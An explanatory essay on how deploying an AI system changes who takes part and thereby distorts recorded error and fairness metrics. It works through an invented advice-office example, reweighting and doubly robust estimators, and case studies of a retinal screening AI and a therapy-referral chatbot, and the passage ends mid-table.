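# Evaluating deployed AI when deployment changes who takes part

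## How deployment changes whose outcomes are counted

Organisations usually judge a deployed AI system by its record of wrong answers, missed dangerous cases and differences in error rates between groups of users. The record covers only the people who took part. A new system can attract people who would otherwise have stayed away, deter others and change the questions people bring, so its error rate can change even if nobody is treated better or worse than before. Econometricians have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name "sample selection", where selection is the process that determines whose outcomes enter the record. Their standard example is job training, which may raise wages but may also help people find work, and researchers can observe wages only for people who have jobs.

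In this example, an advice office helps people with debts, benefits and housing. The eligible population, meaning everyone who could use it, is 2,000 people. A lottery assigns half of them to a branch with an AI adviser and half to a branch without one. Staff later check the advice and record whether it was wrong, but they can do this only for participants, the people who came. Because the example is invented, we also know how often each branch would have given wrong advice to the people who stayed away.

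| Per 1,000 eligible people | Number | Wrong advice without AI | Wrong advice with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-participants (come to either branch) | 400 | 80 (20%) | 60 (15%) |
| Drawn-in people (come only if there is an AI adviser) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 90 (45%) |
| People who never come | 400 | 140 (35%) | 120 (30%) |
| Everyone eligible | 1,000 | 320 (32%) | 270 (27%) |
| What the office records | | 80 of 400 (20%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |

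The AI adviser lowers the error rate by 5 points in every group, and from 32% to 27% across the eligible population. But the recorded rate rises from 20% to 25%, because the adviser attracted 200 people with complicated cases, which either branch would often have got wrong and the other branch never handled. A manager who compared the two branches' recorded rates would conclude that the adviser does harm, and might well switch it off.

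The lottery makes the two sets of 1,000 people comparable, but not the 400 and the 600 who show up. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, makes the same point about a randomised trial of Job Corps, a large American training programme. Random assignment made the applicants comparable at the start, but it could not make those who later had jobs comparable, because the programme itself affected who was employed.

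### Potential outcomes and potential participation

Statisticians describe such cases by writing down what would happen to each person under both arrangements. Y(1) is a person's outcome with the AI system and Y(0) the outcome without it; in the advice office, Y is 1 for wrong advice and 0 otherwise. These are potential outcomes, since only one of them ever comes about. Participation works the same way. S(1) is 1 if the person would come to the branch with AI, and S(0) is 1 if the person would come to the branch without it. Let D be 1 for anyone whom the lottery sends to the AI branch and 0 for anyone else. The office then observes

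S = D × S(1) + (1 − D) × S(0)

and, only where S = 1, the outcome

Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0).

The two values of S sort the eligible population into four groups, for which the literature has a confusing number of names.

| Group | S(0) | S(1) | Other names | Per 1,000 in the advice office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-participants | 1 | 1 | always-takers, always-observed, survivors | 400 |
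| Drawn-in people | 0 | 1 | compliers, marginal-in, observed only in treatment | 200 |
| Driven-out people | 1 | 0 | defiers, observed only in control | 0 |
| Never-participants | 0 | 0 | never-observed, never-selected | 400 |

A person's group does not depend on how the lottery turns out. *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) notes that the groups exist before the treatment, although actual participation comes after it. Comparing people within one group therefore compares like with like, unlike comparing everyone who came to one branch with everyone who came to the other.

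The advice office has no driven-out people, so it satisfies monotonicity, meaning that the system changes everyone's participation in the same direction or not at all. *Conformalized Lee Inference* (2026) explains that, under monotonicity, the participants without the treatment are all always-participants, while those with the treatment are a mixture of always-participants and drawn-in people. At the AI branch the mixture is two to one. Staff there cannot tell which group a visitor belongs to, because they would need to know whether the visitor would also have come to the other branch.

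The advice office example resembles an earlier medical one, a hypothetical drug trial in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006). The trial measures quality of life after two years, by which time some patients have died. In the trial, 20% of patients would survive with or without the drug, scoring 900 with it and 700 without it. Another 40% would survive only with the drug and score 600. A further 20% would survive only without it and score 800, so monotonicity fails. The remaining 20% would die either way. Survivors average 700 on the drug and 750 off it, so the drug appears to lower quality of life. But it raises the score by 200 for the patients who would survive either way, who are the only ones with a score under both arrangements.

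Rubin refuses to assign a quality of life to a dead patient. He treats the value as undefined, and filling it in would mean deciding how much poor health is worth compared with death. By contrast, someone who stayed at home instead of going to the advice office has a real problem that the office could have advised on, and the advice would have been right or wrong. An error rate for all 1,000 people is therefore meaningful, even if nobody can observe it.

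### Effect and composition

With monotonicity, the recorded difference between the branches has two parts. Write A(1) and A(0) for the error rates of always-participants with and without AI, N(1) for the error rate of drawn-in people with AI, and q for the drawn-in share of participants at the AI branch. Then

recorded difference = [A(1) − A(0)] + q × [N(1) − A(1)].

The first bracket is the effect on always-participants, 15% − 20% = −5 points. The rest is the change in composition. Drawn-in people make up one third of the AI branch's visitors, and their error rate is 30 points higher than that of always-participants, so they add 10 points. The sum is the recorded +5. If the system also drives people out, composition also includes their effect on the average without the system. In Rubin's trial, the patients whom the drug saves lower the treated average from 900 to 700, and the patients whom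 it kills raise the untreated average from 700 to 750. Composition therefore contributes −250, which outweighs the benefit of 200 and leaves the treated average 50 below the untreated one.

Lee and Liu (2024), in *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection*, use a different split. They hold the treated participants fixed and compare their outcomes with what they would have been without the treatment. In the advice office, the 600 visitors to the AI branch would have had 180 errors without AI, or 30%, so the effect is again −5 points and composition again +10. The two splits agree because the AI adviser helps every group equally. If it had cut the drawn-in people's error rate from 50% to 40%, the recorded difference would have been +3.3 points. The first split would still give an effect of −5, with +8.3 for composition, while Lee and Liu's would give −6.7 and +10. Both would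 be correct, but for different sets of people. *Treatment effects at the margin* (2025) applies a similar split to employers before and after a reform, and further divides the composition part into the arrival of different types of firm and a shift in weight among firms of the same types.

An evaluator cannot tell which of these splits is correct, because the office knows only that 80 of 400 visitors and 150 of 600 visitors got wrong advice, not how the 150 divide between the groups. The totals would be the same if 120 of the 150 were always-participants and 30 were drawn-in people. The AI adviser would then have raised the always-participants' error rate from 20% to 30%, and the newcomers' easy cases would have hidden half of that increase in the overall rate. Lee and Liu note that their own split has the same problem, since the data do not identify what the treated participants' outcomes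 would have been without treatment, and separating the two parts therefore requires further assumptions.

### The metrics and how selection moves them

The share of wrong answers is the simplest metric, but evaluating a system that classifies cases requires a few more. Suppose the AI adviser also flags visitors with an urgent problem, such as an eviction within the week. Of 100 visitors, 20 have an urgent problem. The adviser flags 16 of them, along with 8 of the other 80.

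Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-urgent cases that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flagged cases that are urgent, here 16 of 24, or 67%. Calibration applies to systems that give probabilities. If the adviser gives each of 50 visitors a 30% chance of having an urgent problem, it is well calibrated when about 15 of them have one. A gap between groups is the difference in any of these metrics, or a similar one, between two sets of people. If 12 of 60 younger visitors and 12 of 40 older ones get wrong advice, the error rates are 20% and 30%, a gap of 10 percentage points.

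*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system. In that evaluation, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients.

Some of these metrics depend directly on the mix of cases. Let half of the 100 visitors have urgent problems, and leave the sensitivity and the false-positive rate as they were. The adviser now flags 40 urgent cases and 5 others, and its predictive value climbs from 67% to 89% although it has not improved in any way. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) gives the general relation, in which p is the share of positive cases (here, urgent ones):

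false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − predictive value)/predictive value × sensitivity.

If p changes, at least one of the other three must change too. This is because calibration and the false-positive rate measure the same false positives as shares of different groups, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains. Among the first 100 visitors, the 8 false positives are 10% of the non-urgent cases and 33% of the flagged ones.

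Selection can also distort measured sensitivity and false-positive rates. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated 10,000 cases and a classifier with exactly correct probabilities, whose true sensitivity and predictive value were both 75%. They then hid some of the outcomes. When hard cases, those with probabilities near one half, were more likely to stay in the record, measured sensitivity and predictive value both fell to 63%. When easy cases were more likely to stay, both rose to 85%. The classifier still appeared well calibrated in both simulations. When selection depended on the outcome itself, with negative cases twice as likely to stay as positive ones, sensitivity remained at 75%, but predictive value fell to 61% and the classifier appeared to overstate risks. Evaluators who know which kind of selection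 is present can choose a metric that it doesn't distort, but they usually don't know.

### Participation and three problems that resemble it

A recorded rate can also move for reasons other than a change in who takes part, and the remedies differ.

In the simplest case, people decide whether to take part in response to the system. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models job candidates who must pass an automatic screen and then a costly test, such as a trial period. The firm publishes the screen's precision for each group of candidates, and a candidate applies only if their group's precision is at least as high as the cost of the test, where getting the job is worth 1. At a cost of 0.6, a group with a precision of 70% applies and a group with 50% stays away. The screen's accuracy among applicants can then be higher than, lower than or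 the same as its accuracy among all candidates, and the paper constructs examples of each. The experiments simulate candidates' behaviour, so they show that these outcomes are possible but not how often they occur. People may also leave after they have started using a system. In the model of *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), users who meet more errors are more likely to leave, so the group that the system serves worse makes up a shrinking share of the remaining users and counts for less and less in an average over them.

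The same people may instead bring different cases. Suppose each of 100 visitors has a simple question, which the office gets wrong 10% of the time, and a hard one, which it gets wrong 40% of the time. They bring the simple question at first, but once the office puts an AI tool on its website, they settle that one at home and bring the hard one. The office's recorded error rate rises from 10% to 40%, even though the same people come and staff answer each question as well as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays stable. Whether this is a separate problem from selection depends on the unit counted. An evaluator who counts questions instead of people would call it selection, because the simple questions stopped reaching the office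 and the hard ones started to.

With selective labels, people take part, but an earlier decision determines whether their outcomes are observed. The usual example is bail, where, as *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains, a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. An AI system can hide the outcomes needed to evaluate it in the same way. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict laboratory results, then simulated alerts that advise doctors against ordering tests with predictable results. If doctors comply, the tests whose results the models predict most confidently are never run, and only the uncertain ones remain in the record. On those remaining tests, the models' measured ability to rank abnormal results above normal ones fell by up to 20%, even though the models had not changed. A hospital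 that did not account for the missing tests could mistake this drop for a failing model and stop using a tool that works.

Finally, the system may change the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as a situation where making a prediction can alter the reality it concerns, so that the prediction defeats or fulfils itself. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would fall ill without help. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent 40 of the illnesses. Only 20 of the flagged patients fall ill, so the model's predictive value is 20% instead of 60%, even though the hospital records every patient's outcome and nobody has joined or left. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) distinguishes a decision's effect on the outcome from selective labels, though one decision can cause both.

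Papers use the term "performative prediction" more loosely than these distinctions suggest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* also defines it as any shift in the data that follows the deployment of a predictive model, which would include a change of participants. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) uses the term more narrowly and treats users joining and leaving as something that work on performative prediction had not studied. The narrower definition is more useful to an evaluator because the two problems require different information. Studying participation requires knowing something about the people who are missing, while studying performative prediction requires knowing something about what would have happened to the people who are present.

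*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how much damage hidden outcomes can do on their own. It starts from a known result about developers who repeatedly retrain a model on the population that its last version produced. If everyone's outcomes are available and the population does not respond too strongly to changes in the model, retraining settles on a stable model that is the best choice for the population it produces. The paper then removes the outcomes of the people the model rejects. Put in terms of lending, its counterexample has two types of applicant, 90% of one and 10% of the other, who would all repay and who do not react to the model. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, which cannot be negative. It gives the common type a score of −θ and the rare type a score of +θ, and the lender accepts any score of zero or more. When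 the model is trained on everybody, the best θ is zero, and everyone gets a loan. When θ starts above zero and the model is trained only on past borrowers, the data include only the rare type, and retraining pushes θ to its maximum. The lender keeps refusing 90 of every 100 applicants, even though they would all have repaid, and every loan it does make is repaid.

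## Which people a metric should describe

The lender in the last example can truthfully report that every borrower repays. This figure misleads only someone who wanted to know about applicants. Any correction for selection therefore starts with choosing a target population, the set of people the metric is meant to describe. The evaluator has to make this choice because it can't be settled by statistical methods. The advice office has four plausible target populations.

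| Target population | Wrong advice without AI | Wrong advice with AI | Question | Who might ask it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible (1,000) | 32% | 27% | How good would the advice be if everyone came? | A council that plans to send every household in debt to the office |
| Always-participants (400) | 20% | 15% | Has the AI adviser helped or harmed the people who would have come anyway? | The manager who must decide whether to keep it |
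| Participants after deployment (600) | 30% | 25% | How often is the advice wrong now, and how often would it be wrong for the same people without AI? | An insurer, or staff planning how many cases to check |
| Drawn-in people (200) | 50% | 45% | Are people who came because of the AI adviser better off for coming? | A charity that pays for outreach |

Every row shows a fall of 5 points only because the invented adviser helps all groups equally. A real adviser might handle simple questions well and complicated ones badly, and then some rows could show a benefit and others none.

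Some of these questions can be answered without correcting the recorded figures. An insurer who wants to know how often the AI branch gives wrong advice today can use the recorded 25%. The council's question requires the most correction, because it is about 400 people who never come to either branch.

Economists often settle for measuring the effect on always-participants, since only they would have a recorded outcome under both arrangements. But who belongs to this group depends on the two arrangements being compared. If the branch without AI improved its telephone line, some drawn-in people would take part there too and become always-participants, so the target population would change even though the AI adviser had not. The effects on always-participants reported by two offices may therefore apply to quite different people.

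The figures for drawn-in people also need care. The 50% describes visits to a branch without AI, which these people would never make. They would instead get no advice or ask a friend, and the table doesn't show how that turns out. A system that drives people away raises the same question about how they fare without a service they used to have.

### Missing outcomes and outcomes that do not exist

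In Rubin's drug trial, the patients who died had no quality of life to measure. Statisticians call this "truncation by death", a term they use for any outcome that an earlier event leaves undefined, including the wage of someone without a job. *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002) gave the standard method, which is to compare outcomes only within groups like the four at the advice office. A patient who moves abroad during a trial is a different case, because they still have a quality of life, but the researchers didn't record it.

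The difference matters because a missing value exists and better data could supply it. Diabetes can damage the retina (retinopathy), and a patient who skips an eye exam either has this damage or doesn't. A clinic could estimate how many of the patients who stayed away have it by examining a random sample of them. But a person who was unemployed last month earned no wage, so no survey could find one.

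Advice never given falls between these cases. Someone who stayed at home received no wrong advice, so there is no error to count and no resulting harm. An evaluator can still ask what the office would have said, but the answer depends on which adviser the person would have seen and what they would have told the adviser, so the evaluator has to specify both. Economists face the same task when they replace a missing wage with the wage an employer would have offered.

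Another option is to redefine the outcome so that everyone has one. Among the 1,000 eligible people, the share who received correct advice rises from 32% without AI to 45% with it, so the adviser looks like a large improvement. But the share who received wrong advice also rises, from 8% to 15%, so the adviser looks harmful. Both measures cover everyone, and the lottery makes both comparisons fair. The results conflict because the first measure counts no advice the same as wrong advice, while the second counts it the same as correct advice.

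### Eye exams at Johns Hopkins

Doctors recommend yearly eye exams for people with diabetes because retinopathy often has no symptoms until it is advanced, but many patients don't get them. In 2020 Johns Hopkins Medicine, a large American health system, began equipping some of its primary care clinics with an AI system that photographs the retina and gives a diagnosis without a specialist. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared the clinics that had adopted the system by 2021 with those that never did. The study included every adult with diabetes whom the clinics managed, more than 17,000 in each of the two years studied, and counted a patient as examined after either an AI exam or a conventional one.

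| Share of patients with an annual eye exam | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black patients | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White patients | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |
| Asian patients | 61.1% | 60.9% | 43.4% | 41.3% |
| Patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) | 30.2% | 43.8% | 36.2% | 31.6% |

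After weighting for differences in recorded traits such as age, race, insurance and income, Huang and colleagues estimated that testing rose by 7.6 percentage points more at the AI clinics than elsewhere (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1). Among Black patients, they estimated that testing rose by 12.2 points at the AI clinics and fell by 0.6 points at the others.

The clinics did not adopt the system at random, and the pandemic disrupted care between the two years. Patients at the AI clinics were also poorer, with an average household income of about $63,400 in 2021, compared with about $98,000 at the others. Weighting can adjust for that difference, but not for others, such as more energetic staff at the clinics that adopted first. The paper calls for a randomised trial in adults, like the one that Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) ran with young patients. One of the paper's authors,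 Michael Abràmoff, is a director of and consultant to Digital Diagnostics, the company that makes the system, and has patents connected with it. The other authors declared no competing interests.

If the increase is real, it complicates any later study of what the exams find. Black patients were 47% of all patients at the AI clinics in both 2019 and 2021, but their share of those examined rose from about 47% to 50%. The mix of patients examined within each racial group changed too. If the AI system drove nobody away and testing would otherwise have stayed at its 2019 level, about one in five of the Black patients examined in 2021 were examined because of the system, compared with about one in ten of the White patients.

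Newly examined patients may well differ from the rest. They may have more disease because they went years without an exam, or less because they stayed away when their eyes gave them no trouble. Huang and colleagues report who had an exam but not the results, so the figures below are invented, except for the AI system's accuracy. In its main clinical trial, the system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease. The example assumes that the system examines everyone with that accuracy for both races, and that 20% of the patients who would have come anyway have retinopathy, whatever their race.

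| Disease among newly examined patients | Disease rate, Black patients | Disease rate, White patients | Predictive value, Black patients | Predictive value, White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 24% | 22% | 75% | 73% |
| 10% | 18% | 19% | 67% | 69% |

In the second row, an analyst would find that Black patients have more disease and that their positive results are more often correct. In the third row, both findings reverse. Yet in every row the device is equally accurate for both races, and disease is equally common in both races among new patients and among old patients. The gaps are small, but so are many of the gaps that auditors look for. There may also be a real difference in risk, since earlier studies that Huang and colleagues cite found that Black patients with type 2 diabetes were more likely to develop retinopathy. An analyst who has data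 only on examined patients cannot tell how much of a gap comes from risk and how much from the change in who gets an exam.

A group's share of the patients who see a specialist is easily confused with its members' chance of being referred to one. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) announced that African American patients were more likely to be referred to an eye specialist if an AI system had screened them, 64.9% against 44.4%. But the follow-up study it described started from 3,745 people who had visited the health system's eye institute, 393 after an AI test and 3,352 after an ordinary referral from their doctor. The percentages appear to be African Americans' share of each of these groups, not their chance of a referral. Part of the difference could reflect which clinics had the AI system, because in 2021 Black patients made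 up 47.5% of patients at the AI clinics and 32.5% at the others.

The abstract of the study, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026), adds that the AI system led to a referral only after a positive or inconclusive result. The patients it referred should therefore have disease more often than those doctors referred routinely, even if the AI system and the doctors started with equally healthy patients. A specialist comparing disease rates by race among arriving patients would also pick up this difference. Abràmoff is again a co-author, and the announcement lists him as an investor in the company.

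### A chatbot for referrals to therapy

NHS Talking Therapies is the English health service's programme for anxiety and depression, and most people enter it by referring themselves. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, has appraised digital tools for these referrals. In the appraisal's *Committee discussion*, clinical experts estimated that about 670,000 people a year complete an assessment and go on to treatment, or 13% of people with these conditions.

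Limbic, a London company, sells a chatbot that guides people through referral on a mental health service's website. Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues studied 129,400 referrals to 28 services in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*. Half of the services had introduced the chatbot, and the researchers matched each of these with a similar service that used an ordinary web form. They reported that referrals rose 15% at the chatbot services and 6% at the others between the three months before the chatbot's launch and the three months after it.

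The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, an outside commentary, gives the underlying counts. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 with the chatbot, an increase of 17.5%. Dividing the increase by the later total gives the published 15%. Referrals of Black patients rose by 40% at chatbot services and 4% at the others, and those of Asian patients by 39% and 8%. Referrals of non-binary people rose by 179% at chatbot services and fell by 5% at the others.

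All six authors list Limbic as an affiliation, and the services decided whether to adopt the chatbot. Still, the outcome is a count over whole services, so it does not depend on which patients chose to use the chatbot. If referrals at the chatbot services would otherwise have grown as they did elsewhere, about one in ten of their later referrals, and about one in four of those for Black patients, came from people the chatbot drew in.

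Those newcomers could raise or lower a service's recovery rate. NICE's *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025) cite a review of Talking Therapies that found poorer outcomes among people from South Asian communities, especially Bangladeshi communities. The review also found that people from Black African backgrounds were sometimes more likely to recover than White British patients. A service that attracts more Bangladeshi patients could see its average recovery rate fall even if every patient did as well as before.

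*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) followed 64,862 patients after referral at nine services run by one provider. Of these, 21,568 had come through the chatbot and the rest by telephone, by web form or through a doctor. Among patients who finished treatment, 58% of chatbot users recovered, against 27.4% of the others. Chatbot users also dropped out less often (21.9% against 26.7%). A press release on Business Wire presented these results as proof that AI can improve patient outcomes. Some of the researchers developed and sell the chatbot.

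Comparing chatbot users with telephone users within a service gives much weaker evidence than comparing services, because the patients chose which to use. Suppose a service has 1,000 patients, of whom 300 are highly motivated and recover 60% of the time, while the other 700 recover 30% of the time. If the motivated patients all use the chatbot and the others all telephone, the chatbot users' recovery rate is twice that of the telephone users, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. In that case, the service has 390 recoveries with or without the chatbot.

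Rollwage and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a difference in motivation between chatbot users and other patients. They found that chatbot users had slightly milder problems and adjusted for this. But they measured severity by the level of treatment each patient was assigned after referral, and they argue that the chatbot improves that assignment. The adjustment may therefore remove part of the chatbot's effect or introduce a new bias. They had no demographic information on patients who did not use the chatbot. The recovery figures cover only the roughly 20,300 patients who finished treatment, about a third of the total, and the chatbot may influence who finishes.

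One result in the paper suggests that much of the gap comes from who used the chatbot. The authors credit the higher recovery rate largely to the chatbot's clinical questions, which let therapists prepare. About 3% of chatbot users did not complete these questions, so they also could not use the chatbot to book an assessment directly. Yet 46.9% of them recovered, almost 20 points above the rate for patients who came by other routes. Only 153 of them finished treatment, but chance would explain a difference of only about 8 points. The chatbot might have helped them in some other way, for instance by making a good first impression. But it seems more likely that people who find a service's website and refer themselves through it already had a better chance of recovery than many of those referred by a doctor.

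The researchers' best reply is that, in another of their studies, services with the chatbot had higher overall recovery rates than matched services without it. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, because sorting the same patients between routes cannot change a service's overall recovery rate, as the example of 1,000 patients shows. But Limbic says the chatbot also brings in new patients, and they can change that rate. With one referral in ten coming from patients the chatbot brought in, they alone could account for an overall gain of a point or two, but a much larger gain would be hard to explain that way.

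NICE's committee noted that most of the information on these tools came from the companies or from papers whose authors mostly had company ties. NICE did not consider the findings invalid for that reason, but its experts wanted studies comparing patients who use the tools with those who come by traditional routes. Such studies would need to account for differences between the two groups, because adding another 60,000 patients who chose their own route would only make the estimate more precise.

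### Whether to correct at all

The main finding in both deployments is that more people came. An evaluator who reports only the effect on always-participants omits that finding. At the Johns Hopkins AI clinics, this would leave out perhaps one in five of the Black patients examined, whose disease might otherwise have gone unnoticed. At the advice office, it would leave out 110 people who got correct advice and would otherwise have had none.

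Reporting only the always-participants would also leave out 90 people who got wrong advice. Wrong answers at the office rise from 80 to 150 per 1,000 eligible people, and the 70 additional ones may cause people to lose a home or a benefit payment. A supplier who quotes only the drop from 20% to 15% among always-participants is hiding these mistakes, even if the statistics behind the drop are sound.

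The argument for correcting the error rate is that acting on the recorded one can leave people worse off. The AI branch could cut its recorded error rate from 25% to 15% by turning away all 200 drawn-in people. Nobody would get better advice, and 110 people would lose correct advice. A funder who ranks offices by recorded error rates rewards turning such people away and penalises any office that reaches people with harder problems. The funder would also favour an AI system that deters people with complicated cases, perhaps by asking so many questions that those with several debts give up.

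I think the objections to correcting the error rate apply only to publishing a corrected rate on its own. An evaluator can report how many more people came, what the system did for those who would have come anyway, and how the newcomers fared, without including access in the error rate. Whoever decides about the system must still weigh these results against each other, which requires saying how bad wrong advice is compared with no advice.

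Suppose correct advice is worth 1, no advice 0 and wrong advice −c. With the AI adviser, 130 more people get correct advice and 70 more get wrong advice, so the total changes by 130 − 70c, which is positive when c is below about 1.9. For the people the adviser draws in, the change is 110 − 90c, which is negative when c is above about 1.2. If c is 1.5, meaning wrong advice does one and a half times as much harm as correct advice does good, the adviser does good overall, but the people it draws in would on average have been better off with no advice. The office might then keep the adviser for its existing visitors and send newcomers with complicated cases to a specialist.

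## Reweighting when recorded traits explain participation

The true error rates, 32% without AI and 27% with it, cover many people the advice office never saw. Staff can still recover both rates if participation and wrong advice are linked only through a trait they have recorded. Suppose that trait is the difficulty of the case, and that staff know it for everyone eligible, including the people who stayed away.

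| Per 1,000 eligible people | Simple cases | Complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always-participants | 350 | 50 |
| Drawn-in people | 25 | 175 |
| People who never come | 200 | 200 |
| Everyone eligible | 575 | 425 |
| Wrong advice without AI | 15% | 55% |
| Wrong advice with AI | 10% | 50% |

Within each branch, the error rate depends only on difficulty. Seven in eight drawn-in people have complex cases, compared with one in eight always-participants, so drawn-in people get wrong advice more often.

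Reweighting assumes that, among people with the same recorded traits, participation is unrelated to the outcome. Statisticians call this assumption "selection on observables" or "missing at random". At the office, it means that complex cases go wrong as often among people who come in as they would have among people who stay at home. The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of person has some chance of taking part. If nobody with a complex case came to the branch without AI, we could not learn from its records how well that branch handles such cases.

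*Double machine learning for sample selection models* (Bia, Huber and Lafférs, 2020) also requires that the outcome not affect whether it is recorded. A chat service that learns of wrong answers only from complaints violates this condition, no matter how many traits it records.

Let X stand for a person's recorded traits and π(X) for the share of eligible people with those traits who take part. Give each participant's outcome a weight of 1/π(X), and count everyone else as zero. Among all eligible people with traits X, the average is then

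π(X) × (error rate among participants with traits X) × 1/π(X).

The two π(X) terms cancel and leave the error rate among participants with traits X. By assumption, everyone else with those traits would have had the same rate. Averaging over all n eligible people therefore gives the error rate for the whole population:

estimated error rate = (1/n) × the sum of S × Y / π(X).

This is the inverse-probability-weighted estimate. At the advice office it works as follows, with fractions because the counts are averages.

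| Branch and difficulty | Visitors | Eligible | Weight | Recorded errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, simple | 350 | 575 | 1.64 | 52.5 | 86.25 |
| Without AI, complex | 50 | 425 | 8.50 | 27.5 | 233.75 |
| With AI, simple | 375 | 575 | 1.53 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| With AI, complex | 225 | 425 | 1.89 | 112.5 | 212.5 |

The weighted errors add up to 320 per 1,000 without AI and 270 with it, which are the true 32% and 27%.

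Other target populations need other weights. To describe only the people who stayed away, the office would weight each visitor by (1 − π)/π. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) uses this weighting to represent cases without a recorded outcome. At the AI branch, it gives 120 errors among 400 people, which is the correct rate of 30%. For always-participants, the office can weight the AI branch's visitors to match the other branch's mix of seven simple cases to one complex case. This gives 15%, which is also correct, and staff need to know how difficult the cases were only for the people who came.

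If staff do not record difficulty, everyone at a branch gets the same weight and the estimates go back to 20% and 25%. A rough record only partly fixes this. Suppose staff judge difficulty with a short form that correctly classifies 80% of simple cases and 80% of complex ones. Reweighting on the form's result gives 22.4% without AI and 25.7% with it, so the adviser still appears to do harm.

### Doubly robust estimates

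With one trait, the office can simply count who came. With thirty traits, most combinations describe only one or two people, so evaluators have to estimate π(X) with a statistical model. They can also build a second model, m(X), which predicts the error rate from the same traits. A doubly robust estimate uses both:

estimated error rate = the average over all eligible people of m(X) + S × (Y − m(X)) / π(X).

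The evaluator first predicts an error rate for everyone in the population, then measures how far participants' actual errors differ from those predictions. The evaluator weights these differences to represent the whole population and adds the weighted average to the average prediction.

Suppose the branch without AI uses a poor outcome model that predicts a 20% error rate for everybody. Among simple cases, the model predicts 70 errors where 52.5 occurred, a miss of −17.5, which becomes −28.75 after weighting. Among complex cases, it predicts 10 errors where 27.5 occurred, a miss of 17.5, which becomes 148.75. Together, the weighted misses add 120 errors per 1,000 people, raising the estimate from 20% to the true 32%. Suppose instead that the outcome model is right but the weights are wrong, with every visitor counted 2.5 times. The misses within each level of difficulty add up to zero, so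 the estimate is still 32% despite the wrong weights. If the outcome model and the weights are both wrong in these ways, the estimate is 20%.

Machine learning can handle many traits, but its predictions are usually slightly off, because the algorithms deliberately smooth over detail and can also mistake noise for a pattern. "Double machine learning", a method named in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016), limits the damage in two ways, which *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) calls essential. One is a formula that small errors in either model barely affect, a property known as Neyman orthogonality. The doubly robust formula has it, since its bias is the average of

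(error in m) × (1 − true π / estimated π).

If the outcome model is 5 points too high and the participation model overstates everyone's chance of taking part, so that the ratio of the true chance to the estimated one is 0.9, the bias is only half a point. The other safeguard is cross-fitting. The evaluator splits the data in half, trains the models on one half, computes the estimate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. This way, no model makes predictions for cases it was trained on.

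Bia and colleagues extended the method to trials and programmes where researchers must correct for both who gets the treatment and whose outcome they observe. Their weights divide by the product of two probabilities, that of receiving the treatment the person received and that of having an observed outcome. They applied the method to women in the Job Corps data and found some evidence that training raised wages in the longer run. They also allow for traits that the treatment changes. For example, an AI adviser that asks more questions might lead staff to classify more cases as complex, so the two branches' records of difficulty would no longer be comparable.

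These methods still assume that the recorded traits explain participation. A doubly robust estimator protects against a badly built model of those traits, although its name can suggest broader protection. It does not help when difficulty is missing from the data, because both models are then wrong.

### Which accuracy metrics survive

Evaluators can weight other metrics in the same way. For sensitivity, they divide the total weight of the urgent cases that the system flagged by the total weight of all urgent cases. Corbin and colleagues showed in simulations that whether a metric needs weighting depends on the metric and on the kind of selection.

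They distinguish three classes of selection, following a standard classification of missing data. In selection completely at random, outcomes go missing by chance. In selection at random, the probability that an outcome is missing depends only on recorded traits. In selection not at random, that probability can depend on the outcome itself. They divide these classes into five scenarios, all with the same perfectly calibrated classifier. The table gives the values measured on the cases that stayed in the record. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC summarises predictive value across all levels of sensitivity.

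| Metric | True value | Pure chance | Hard cases stay | Easy cases stay | Negatives stay more | Positives stay more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
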